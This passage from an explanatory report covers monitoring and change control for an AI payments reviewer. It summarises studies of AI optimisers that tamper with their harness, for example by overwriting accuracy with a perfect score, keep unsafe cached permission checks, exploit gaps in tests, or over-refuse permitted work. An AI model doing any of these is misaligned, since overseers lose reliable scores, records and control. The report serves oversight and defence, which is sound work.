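- If only the live test raises an alarm, or the anchor alarm comes too late, the system has drifted.

Li tested this on ratings of AI assistants' answers and of summaries, with 60 runs for each condition. Each run had 1,200 items, with the change at item 300. With 200 anchors, the typical delay before the anchor alarm was as follows.

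| Change in the judge | Assistants' answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial drop in scores | 120 items | 140 items |
| Stricter scoring prompt | 370 items | 205 items |
| More lenient model | 498 items | 555 items |

At one anchor for every five items, these delays correspond to between 24 and 111 anchors, which the payments company could run in a night. The lenient model, the dangerous kind of reviewer for payments, took the longest to detect and went undetected in 10 of the 60 runs on summaries.

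The method fails badly when there are too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the live test usually triggered first, and the rule wrongly attributed the drift to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A short guard window causes the same mistake. With the stricter prompt on assistants' answers, the rule made this mistake in 29 of 120 runs when the window was 50 items, and in 10 when it was 300.

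More anchors don't solve every problem. If the judge and the system drift together, the rule flags only the judge, so someone has to fix the judge and then check the system again. A change that affects one topic may not show up in the average. The anchors also become outdated when the standard itself changes, for example when the company decides that an unconfirmed change of address is now a reason to stop a payment. And the live test missed 17 of 60 real declines in the assistants' answers, so it is only moderately reassuring when neither test detects drift.

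Li's rule doesn't distinguish a new prompt from a new model, since both count as a change in the judge. It also doesn't distinguish new invoices from a changed agent. The company can rerun old prompts to find out whether the prompt or the model changed, and give the agent stored invoices to find out whether the invoices or the agent changed.

The agent's reasoning setting matters in that last check. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then questioned it about other subjects. With reasoning on, it answered like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. The company should test the agent at every reasoning setting it might use, including a cheaper one that someone may switch to later. The reviewer can help with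 this comparison despite its mistakes, because a constant bias affects the results before and after a change equally, but it will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

### A routine for the payments reviewer

Suppose the company has an anchor set of 200 bad and 300 harmless payments. The people and software that tune the prompt never see the individual results. For 2,000 payment requests a day, a reasonable starting schedule would be:

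| Check | How often |
|---|---|
| Run 25 bad and 25 harmless anchors and update the bets | Daily |
| Compare the mix of suppliers, amounts and changed bank details with last month's | Daily |
| Have staff investigate 50 random payments that the reviewer allowed | Daily |
| Run the whole anchor set with the current and original prompts | Weekly, and before a new prompt or model goes live |
| Give the agent 100 stored invoices, with real payments switched off | Weekly, and after any change to the agent |
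| Add newly confirmed frauds and recheck old labels | Every three months |

The company now needs four bets, because it watches for rises and falls in both misses and false alarms. To keep the total chance of signaling drift when there is none at 10%, it must raise the alarm level from 20 to 40. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 15% then takes about 60 bad anchors, or two to three days. Meanwhile, the reviewer would let through about five extra bad payments, worth up to 50,000 dollars. If that is too much, the company can run more anchors each night. When it updates the anchor set, it should run the old and new sets side by side and restart the bets, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the new cases for drift.

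If an alarm sounds, staff should check the reviewer first, because they can't interpret its verdicts on live payments until they know it is working.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The anchor verdicts have changed, and the previous prompt restores them | Roll back the prompt |
| The anchor verdicts have changed, and no earlier prompt restores them | Roll back the model if the old one is available, and otherwise retune the prompt for the new one |
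| The anchors are steady, but the agent handles stored invoices differently | Roll back the agent and leave the reviewer alone |
| The anchors and the agent are steady, but staff find more missed fraud | Retune the prompt with recent cases |
| Only the mix of payments has changed | Label a sample of the new kind, and retune if the reviewer misses too many |
| The miss rate is above 10%, and no tested version is available | Halt approval by the reviewer |
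| The reviewer gives nearly every payment the same rating | Halt approval by the reviewer until a tested version is running |

A retuned prompt needs testing on fresh held-out cases before release, because its old certificate doesn't cover it. An old prompt also needs testing on the anchor set before it goes back into use, because it may have passed its original test on a model that no longer exists.

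During a halt, the reviewer can still stop payments but can't approve them. Finance staff couldn't check 2,000 requests a day, so they would start with urgent bills and hold the rest, and suppliers would soon complain. The company should decide in advance who can order a halt and who can end one, and neither should be a manager whose bonus depends on paying on time.

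## When an AI system does the tuning

The payments company could give an AI system the job of improving its reviewer. Such an optimiser works in a loop:

1. It runs the current harness on a set of tasks and collects the failures.
2. It proposes edits that might prevent them.
3. It runs each edited version on a test.
4. It keeps the version with the best score and starts again from there.

Lin and colleagues improved their coding harness this way, and some research systems let the optimiser rewrite most of an agent's code.

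A finance manager might try five edits in a week and knows what the test is for, while an optimiser can try hundreds and keeps whatever scores highest, regardless of why. Suppose one edit in 200 raises the score by accident, perhaps because the software now skips invoices it can't read. In 300 attempts, the optimiser has a 78% chance of making at least one such edit, which it may then keep and build on. This can happen even if the model proposing the edits isn't trying to cheat. An optimiser also won't leave a file alone just because engineers always have, so the line between frozen and tunable parts has to hold against every edit it can make.

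### Harness tampering

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for edits that cross this line. They define harness tampering as a change that makes a version look better without improving it, or that breaks a rule, such as one on permissions or records. In their opening example, an edit replaces the measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the software saves it.

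Each case has two labels. The first is the function that failed: running a version (execution), scoring it (evaluation), choosing which version to keep (selection), storing the results (recording) or passing material to later rounds (propagation). The second is the obligation that the edit broke. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Obligation | What must hold | A breach at the payments company |
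|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it | The test rewards confident wording |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The report lists three misses when there were nine |
| Procedural integrity | An edit follows the procedure that governs it | A prompt goes live before its test finishes |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within their permitted limits | The optimiser reads the held-out payments |
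| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected objects keep their contents | A label in the anchor set changes |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result belongs to the right version and run | An old prompt's score appears under a new prompt's name |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | The test leaves out the hardest frauds |

Overwriting the accuracy value is a failure of both recording and representational fidelity. Both labels depend only on what changed, so even an unintentional bug counts as tampering if it breaks an obligation.

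Edits in real runs have no verified labels, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three self-improving systems. One edit in each pair broke an obligation, and the other did a similar job in the same place without breaking it. When the researchers pointed to particular lines and asked whether they were tampering, the best auditor, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

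Finding the lines without help is harder. Opus 5 found 84.2% of the seeded tampering and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless edits. For real runs, the researchers chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost about a twentieth as much. It found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. A small model they trained for the task found 83.4% but flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so it was of little use as an auditor on its own.

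Luna then read the published records of five systems. Four improve agents or their workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, automates research, and its agents edit shared workspaces without evolving their own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Records too incomplete to tell |
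| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These rates are hard to interpret because Luna's 6.3% false-positive rate applies to a single seeded edit, while the table counts whole iterations, which may contain many edits. If each harmless edit had an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, an iteration with three of them would have an 18% chance of at least one. False alarms alone could therefore produce AFlow's rate. Reaching ADAS's rate would take about 29 harmless edits per iteration, but that many would produce 1.8 findings on average, whereas Luna reported 1.12. Independent false alarms are therefore a poor explanation for ADAS's rate, though Luna may have flagged the same harmless habit nearly every time.

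Other errors could make the true rates higher or lower. The harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the seeded tampering. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of its predictions by hand, but this doesn't verify the rates for the five systems. The figures are reason enough to inspect such systems, but they are too uncertain to use for ranking. The breakdown by function is even less reliable. It puts 59% of HyperAgents' findings in evaluation, but Luna identified the right function for only 40% of the seeded edits, with missed edits counted as wrong.

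In HyperAgents and DGM, findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations (last column). An auditor that reads only the latest edit would miss them, so the company should also have an auditor read all the differences between the current harness and the original.

### Unsafe changes that survive their own discovery

Finding a fault doesn't remove it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that must act only with permission. An AI editor repeatedly revised each program, usually to make it more efficient. One revision saved the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when a version number changed. This was more efficient and passed every test.

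The researchers then changed the rules so that someone further up a chain of permissions could revoke access without changing that version number. The saved answers became out of date, and programs that relied on them acted without permission. The payments company would have the same problem if an optimiser saved the result of a supplier check and the company later began suspending suppliers through a separate list.

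After the rule change, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs remained correct, as did the original programs, which checked every time.

The result depended on how the loop chose a program to run. Many self-improving systems keep an archive of earlier versions and their scores. In 22 of 48 runs built from the components of two such systems, choosing by the old scores kept an unsafe program in use through 100 rounds of editing, even though the archive already contained a correct one. The scores were accurate and nobody had tampered with them, but they came from a test that no longer covered the rules. Choosing by current tests gave a correct program in all 48 runs, as judged by those tests.

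An optimiser chooses one program to edit next and one to put into use, and the two can be different. A separate comparison of 72 runs shows which of these choices needs the current tests.

| Tests used to choose the program to edit | Tests used to choose the program to run | Unsafe on the current tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 23 |
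| Old | Current | 0 | 2 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 |

Retesting only the program to be edited did not change final safety. Retesting the program to be run removed every failure that the current tests could detect. The last column, which comes from tests the optimiser never saw, shows that even current tests can miss failures.

Unsafe programs also stayed in use because many loops follow the seemingly cautious rule of keeping the current version when every proposed edit fails, even if the current version has failed too. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair, with two proposals for each. In 14 cases both proposals failed. Keeping the current program left it unsafe in all 14, while going back to the original program restored safety each time.

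Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program. In another comparison, three editors worked on 42 failed programs for six rounds. When they kept revising the failed version, 14 programs were still unsafe, compared with one when they started again from the original. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, and one editor repaired all its programs either way.

In the main study, two arrangements ended with fully correct programs. One ran the full set of tests on each version before use. The other rolled back to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or paused if none did. Both cut running costs by more than 43% on average, before counting the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if a program is used only briefly. The study used controlled tasks that had reliable tests and started from a correct program. The payments company has neither advantage,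 since even its original reviewer misses some fraud, so it needs a rule for pausing the reviewer as well as an old version to restore.

### Repairs that break something else

An edit can fix the fault that prompted it but damage another part of the system. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes itself a new rule when its work goes wrong, and a gate outside the agent's control decides whether to keep the rule. The paper measured how often the gate caught rules that caused this kind of damage.

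When possible, the gate replays up to three earlier failures and up to two cases that scored well. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one of the failures. No score in any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more.

After such replays the gate rejected 383 rules. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the original fault but lowered a score that had been good. The gate approved another 420, so about a third of the rules that fixed the original fault did detectable damage elsewhere. An optimiser judged only on whether it fixed that fault would have kept all 211. Some of the 211 may be chance results, since an agent's scores vary between runs and a drop of 0.05 is small. But the gate protected at most two cases at a time, so it must have missed some damage.

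The gate was much weaker where it couldn't replay old cases. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it instead checked whether the fault returned in the next three sessions, and it rejected no rules.

Approving rules one at a time also failed to prevent a gradual decline. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent's average score fell from 0.017 above an unmodified agent's to 0.016 below it, even though every rule had passed the gate. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted or that the growing collection distracted the model. This was the only clear decline among the five runs with enough data to check, which are too few to reliably estimate how common the problem is.

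The system had a second check, which replayed stored cases under all the active rules together. But that check tested for large drops in individual cases, and this loss was small and spread over many tasks. To catch a loss like this, the payments company would need to compare the whole current prompt with the original on its full anchor set, just as it would after a series of edits by people.

The gate's overall benefit is uncertain. Agents with the self-healing harness averaged higher scores than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The study also didn't include a version that accepted every rule without testing it, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the gate and how much from the rules. Running the harness cost 1.72 times as much as running the unmodified agents.

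### What published systems hold fixed

Designers of self-improving systems already freeze some of the parts that an optimiser could use to fake progress.

| System | What the optimiser may edit | What it can't edit | How an edit is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | Declared parts of the harness, such as instructions and limits on tool use | The model, the evaluator and the test protocol | It raises the pass count on one of two sets of tasks without lowering it on the other |
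| MAS-Guard's prompt optimiser | Whatever a specification file permits | The evaluation code and the calculation of its metrics | It meets the objective and limits in the specification file |
| Self-healing harness | The agent's written rules | The evaluator, the gate, the stored cases and the record of approvals | It fixes a fault without measured damage to protected cases |
| L3M | An agent's own tools and its own copy of its instructions | Its permissions, its log and the shared instructions | Tools must pass automatic checks, and a person must publish any change to shared instructions |

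In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model improves the harness it runs in. The model sees its failures on one set of tasks, while a second set, hidden from it, is used only to accept or reject edits. Pass rates rose on both sets for all three models on all three benchmarks. In the best case, GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on tasks that involve operating several apps.

Self-Harness probably somewhat overstates its gains on the hidden tasks, because its loop used those tasks to choose edits. It keeps the current harness when every edit fails, which is sensible only if that harness is safe to run. It also merges edits that passed separately, and these may conflict. The paper acknowledges that higher-stakes changes need a stronger test than an unchanged pass rate. For example, an edit that makes a payments reviewer block one more duplicate but miss one more fraud could leave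 the pass rate unchanged, but the loop shouldn't accept it.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the payments example because its optimiser tunes reviewers, which are models that check other agents' inputs and actions. The optimiser is an AI agent that reads each reviewer's mistakes, rewrites that reviewer's prompt and tests the result. A specification file sets the goal, the data, the permitted edits and the records to keep. The 2,200 development cases come from different datasets than the final tests.

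The agent tries to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless cases allowed, while keeping false alarms at or below 1%:

BA = ((1 − miss rate) + (1 − false-alarm rate)) / 2

Since the false-alarm rate can vary by only one percentage point within the limit, nearly all further improvement has to come from catching more attacks. But nothing limits the miss rate, so the optimiser can still choose a prompt that catches only half the attacks if no other prompt catches more. The payments company needs to limit the miss rate instead. MAS-Guard cut successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the agent's model, but this result is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the optimiser contributed.

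*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon research harness written in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs about a program. An agent may write new tools for itself, but each tool can use only the permissions the agent already has. Proofs cover several of the safety checks, and an edit that breaks a proof won't compile.

An optimiser that edits L3M's own code could get around the proof check by weakening the statement to be proved or adding an assumption, and the weaker proof would still compile. The designers therefore want someone other than the optimiser to control the specification and the evaluation criteria, under a separate permission. The payments company should treat its definition of a bad payment the same way, because a narrower definition would lower the measured miss rate without stopping any more fraud.

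L3M also ties some approvals to a file's exact contents. When a person approves a build file, the software stores a fingerprint of it, and any later edit cancels the approval. The company could do the same for prompts, so that an optimiser can't change a prompt after it is tested.

Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gains from optimising agents inside L3M, so their paper supports the design but doesn't show that it improves results. They do report that agents solved fewer tasks when their actions were restricted. On 37 programming tasks, agents limited to actions that the software could undo or had limited in advance solved 27.0% within three attempts, compared with 41.7% for agents with unrestricted commands. This was an untuned first version, and the gap may narrow.

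### Permissions, grading and logs

In their survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) set out a general rule that a changeable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or logs. They would put the grading scripts, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, allowing only additions to the logs. An edited harness should never be able to give itself wider access than the previous version had. When the safety rules change, engineers should retest archived versions, a step that prevented old scores from keeping unsafe programs in use.

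The three parts protect one another. An optimiser that can widen its own permissions can eventually reach the grader, just as O'Hara, in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, could reach a file by changing who controls it. An optimiser that controls the grader can make a bad edit look good, and people need the logs to find out afterwards.

Software has to enforce the rule, because a written instruction may not work. In one of the survey's experiments, an optimiser wrote a rule telling a coding agent never to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, the agent finished without a proper check six times, compared with three times before the rule. A version with code that blocked such endings never did so, though it also differed in other ways. The numbers are small but consistent with the older case for putting limits outside the model.

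### What read-only protection can't stop

An optimiser that can't edit a test can still exploit the test's weaknesses through edits it is allowed to make. Suppose every invoice with altered bank details in the company's test set also lacks a purchase order number. Without changing any protected file, the optimiser adds a worked example that teaches the reviewer to stop invoices without one. The reviewer now catches all of these frauds in the test, but a fraudster who fills in the number still gets paid.

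Shah and Kathrotia describe a more extreme version, in which search produces programs that memorise the answers to visible tests and fail on hidden ones. They recommend grading on tests that the optimiser never sees. Like a human tuner, the optimiser should learn only whether each prompt passed. Hidden tests won't help if they have the same gap as the visible ones. If nobody has collected a fraudulent invoice with a purchase order number, both sets will reward the same shortcut. Someone who knows how the fraud works has to look for cases the tests leave out.

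A protected grader can also give a misleading score if the harness under test reports its own results, because those results may be inaccurate. The company's grader should run the reviewer itself and compare the verdicts with a fixed list of cases. It should count any missing verdict as an error, so that skipping difficult cases never raises the score. Logs have a similar weakness, because read-only storage preserves only the entries it receives. The payment software should write the log, since it handles every request regardless of what the agent reports.

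An AI auditor can look for permitted edits with suspicious effects. If the optimiser made 20 harmless edits a week, an auditor with Luna's false-positive rate would flag about one, which a person could easily check. At Luna's detection rate, it would miss one tampering edit in four, so the company would still need the hidden tests and the daily sample of payments the reviewer allowed.

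## Deciding which changes reopen the safety case

Tests and auditors can show the payments company what an edit did to its reviewer. The company also needs to know whether the edit undermines the safety case, which gives its reasons for letting the agent pay bills unattended. For each proposed change, someone has to work out whether the case still holds and, if not, how much of it to redo.

### Claims, argument and evidence

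*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, and the argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, including which changes it already allows for and which require an updated case.

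Suppose the payments company's objective is that bad payments released without a person's approval cost no more than 20,000 dollars on an average day. Its argument is a multiplication:

20 bad requests × 10% missed × 10,000 dollars = 20,000 dollars

Three claims supply these figures, and a fourth covers what happens if the reviewer gets worse.

| Claim | Parts it depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
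| Limit: no payment above 10,000 dollars leaves without a person's approval | The payment software, the limit, and the permissions to change either | Inspection of the code, and trial payments above the limit |
| Miss rate: the reviewer misses at most 10% of bad requests | The reviewer's model, settings, prompt and policy text, what it sees, and the mix of fraud | A test on held-out cases |
| Volume: no more than 20 bad requests arrive on an average day | The agent's model, prompt and tools, and the behaviour of suppliers and fraudsters | Records of the bad requests that staff have found |
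| Warning: if the miss rate rises to 15%, staff find out within a week | The anchor set, the scoring rule, the logs and the nightly checks | Trials with a deliberately weakened reviewer |

The volume claim has the weakest support, because the company counts only the bad requests that it catches or later discovers.

A change can reopen a claim by making it false or by making its evidence out of date. Raising the limit to 50,000 dollars makes the limit claim false, and no test of the reviewer can fix that, so the company needs a new argument or a different design. Replacing the reviewer's model may leave the miss-rate claim true, but the company no longer knows because it measured the old model. In that case, it may only need to run a new test.

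This suggests freezing any part of the system if changing it could make a claim false or its evidence out of date. Applied literally, that rule would freeze every word of the reviewer's prompt, since any edit might alter some verdicts. The company can avoid this by basing the miss-rate claim on a requirement that every prompt pass a stated test before it goes live, instead of on one test of one prompt. The company then freezes the test, and staff can edit the prompt's wording without reopening the case.

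The rule works only if the case describes the system clearly. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined an argument that Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming. They couldn't tell whether the argument covered only the model or also the code around it, its long-term memory, its tools and its guardrails. If a case covers only the model, adding tools doesn't formally reopen it, even if they let the system do much more. Barrett and colleagues also want a safety case to state which observed behaviours would invalidate it. They thought this especially important for DeepMind's case because the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to improve some of them.

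### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices have a similar problem. They generally need a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that may improve each time its maker retrains it. A maker can therefore include in its application a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it plans to make. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

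FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The last column shows how the payments company could adapt them.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Version for the payments reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test | Staff may reword the prompt and replace its worked examples, but may not change what the reviewer sees |
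| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | Each prompt runs on cases that nobody used for tuning, and a failed prompt stays out of use |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect | Someone estimates how a shorter prompt and new examples would work together |

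One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the payments reviewer. Software in an intensive care unit monitors patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

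Measuring the margin from the original version limits the gradual decline, or bio-creep, that Feng and colleagues simulated. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the previous one as well.

A similar rule limits losses from one product to the next. Many makers win clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that preceded any changes under that plan. A later version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a separate submission.

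Other examples show what a plan can't cover. The maker of the patient monitor finds that its retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. It needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a retraining that its plan lists, but has to use a different reference standard, which is the method for deciding what the right answers are. It also needs a new submission. Likewise, if the payments company changed how its staff label payments as good or bad, the usual test for a reviewer would no longer be the one the company approved.

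The FDA also wants makers to commit in advance to recording the failure when a version fails and not releasing the change. They can repeat the test if they trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, but they can't keep testing until a version passes by luck. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

The guidance isn't binding and its examples are hypothetical, so it describes a procedure without showing that devices with plans stay safe. The FDA can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan. The payments company has no such regulator for its reviewer, so it needs software that blocks the release of an untested prompt.

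### Aviation: edits that are harmless even when wrong

DO-178C, the main standard for software on board civil aircraft, has a category called user-modifiable software. An airline can change this software without a review by the aviation authority, the aircraft manufacturer or the equipment supplier, as long as the changes stay within constraints set during the original certification. A typical example is the forms pilots use to send routine messages to their airline.

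Under the standard, the system has to stay safe even if the airline makes a mistake in its changes. Hardware, software or the editing tool has to protect the rest of the system from the modifiable part. Engineers must develop any protective software as rigorously as the function it protects. The airline is responsible for testing its changes and keeping records of them.

An airline can change its message form because a fault in the form can't affect anything important, whereas an FDA plan allows a retrained patient monitor because it has passed a test.

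A few parts of the payments system could meet the aviation standard's condition. Finance staff can set the sum above which a person also checks a payment, but they can't breach the 10,000-dollar limit because the software rejects any higher figure. The tone of the explanations would also qualify if a separate model wrote them after the reviewer returned its verdict and nobody relied on them to approve a payment.

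Every edit to the reviewer's own prompt needs a test, as in an FDA plan. A language model reads the whole prompt together, so an edit to the sentences about style can affect how it applies the rules about fraud. In Weng and colleagues' tests, even an irrelevant version number changed some verdicts.

### Changes that slipped through

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct.

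The danger had built up over two decades. The original design from around 1969 put a hot duct close to places where fuel could collect. An air-conditioning unit added around 1979 drew hot air through the ducting in flight. Permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, fitted around 1989, created a new way for fuel to escape. Each change had a sensible purpose, but together they brought fuel and heat into the same space.

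The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. That work was the best opportunity to find the combination, and they missed it. According to the review, BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the review as a warning that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork.

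A payments company might approve a new model, a shorter prompt and a new data source one at a time without assessing their combined effect. It might also treat a year with few reported problems as evidence that the reviewer works, although a lenient reviewer would also report few problems.

Damage can also come from one routine update. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost more than 460 million dollars. Barrett and colleagues describe the outage of July 2024, in which a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems. Many organisations would treat that update as minor because it changed configuration content rather than the program itself. Prompts are often stored as configuration too, so a company should classify a change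 by the safety-case claims it could affect rather than by its file type.

### Containing a change within one part

If any change could reopen the whole safety case, people would put off changes or stop updating the case. A modular safety case limits the work each change requires by dividing the argument into sections, each of which states the claims that other sections may rely on. Habli and colleagues, for example, propose separate but linked arguments about ethics, the whole system, models built for one purpose, and general-purpose models.

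The payments company could divide its safety case into separate modules for the limit, the reviewer, the agent and monitoring. The reviewer's module has to show that the reviewer's miss rate is at most 10%, and the other modules rely on that figure. When the company replaces the reviewer's model, it reopens this module and repeats the test. If the new model passes, the rest of the safety case still holds. Parnas's stable interfaces confine a change to one software module in the same way.

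The method fails if the modules depend on each other in a way nobody wrote down. Suppose the company replaces the reviewer's model with the one the agent already uses. The new reviewer might pass a test on stored requests, most of which the previous agent prepared, but then misread a doctored invoice in the same way as the current agent. The reviewer's module should list its assumptions as well as its guarantees, including the assumption that the agent and the reviewer don't share a model. A change that breaks this assumption would then reopen both modules.

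### Updating the case while the system runs

Change approval covers only the changes that somebody proposes. A provider may update a model, or fraudsters may try new tactics, without notice. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases in 2024 to address this problem, borrowing from safety work on self-driving vehicles.

Cârlan and colleagues attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is a sign that the claim may no longer be true. They also put the argument into a form that software can check against the system's current state. The software can then flag claims that need attention, and people decide how to revise them. They illustrated the method on a template for arguing that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking.

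The payments company could use these indicators:

- For the limit, any payment above 10,000 dollars without a recorded approver. A single one is enough to reopen the claim.
- For the miss rate, the statistical alarm on the anchor set.
- For the volume, the number of bad requests found each week, including those that auditors and suppliers report later.
- For the warning, the number of days staff take to notice a deliberately weakened reviewer in a trial.

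Indicators can't replace approval, because if someone raised the limit without permission, the first sign might be a lost payment of $50,000. Indicators also can't fix a bad argument, and Cârlan and colleagues stress that getting the original argument right matters most, particularly for severe risks. If the company had left a type of fraud out of its anchor set, all four indicators could stay normal while that fraud got through.

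Buhl and colleagues similarly recommend checking the figures in a safety case against experience. For example, if a case assumes that a safeguard succeeds at a certain rate, the developer should measure the actual rate after release. They suggest updating the case at regular intervals or after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions).

A system that learns continuously would need stronger measures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights change as people use them. After thousands of small updates, the original evaluation describes a model that no longer exists. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, re-evaluating it when it drifts too far, and separating stable safety components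 from those that learn, but acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. The payments company has an easier task because it tunes a prompt, so people can read the edits and restore an old version. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights.

### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to meet them. Its lead drafters assumed the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

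A provider that signs the code must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again under conditions set out in Measure 7.6. That measure requires an updated report when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power while the model runs, and material changes in how AI systems use the model. A provider that makes such a change deliberately must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

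Measure 7.6 doesn't list prompts or harnesses, so whether changing one requires an update depends on the effect of the change. A harness that gives the model new tools could require an update, but rewording a prompt to be more polite almost certainly wouldn't. One of the code's opening principles is that an assessment should account for the software that others can reasonably be expected to build around a model. If a provider's assessment already does this, it covers an ordinary new harness.

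METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, comes closer to mentioning prompts. It requires a full reassessment after material changes to a model's capabilities, tendencies, configurations or opportunities to act, or to the assumptions behind accepting the risk. "Configurations" could well include a system prompt. It also calls for lighter tests before the model gets new tools, and for a full reassessment of the most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. METR, which evaluates AI models, presents the document as an illustration, not as its own recommendation.

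Company policies have also focused on significant changes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers changes to how the company deploys an existing model, such as significant new features, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic has since revised that policy, but the rule was useful because it counted small improvements together.

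Buhl and colleagues sketch another way to allow for small improvements. In their example, a developer assumes that a model will gain the ability expected from a year of improvements to its prompts and surrounding code, and argues that it would still be safe. Only improvements beyond this buffer require a new safety case. The buffer is hard to measure, though, and harness edits like those of Lin and colleagues could use it up quickly. A buffer also works better for arguing that a model is too weak to cause harm than for arguing that a reviewer is accurate, because an edit can make a reviewer either better or worse.

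The payments company has to write its own triggers, because none of these rules is aimed at a company that uses other companies' models. The rules also would not cover most of the changes it has to worry about, since a looser definition of "high" can triple its losses without giving the underlying model any new ability.

### The criticism from safety engineers

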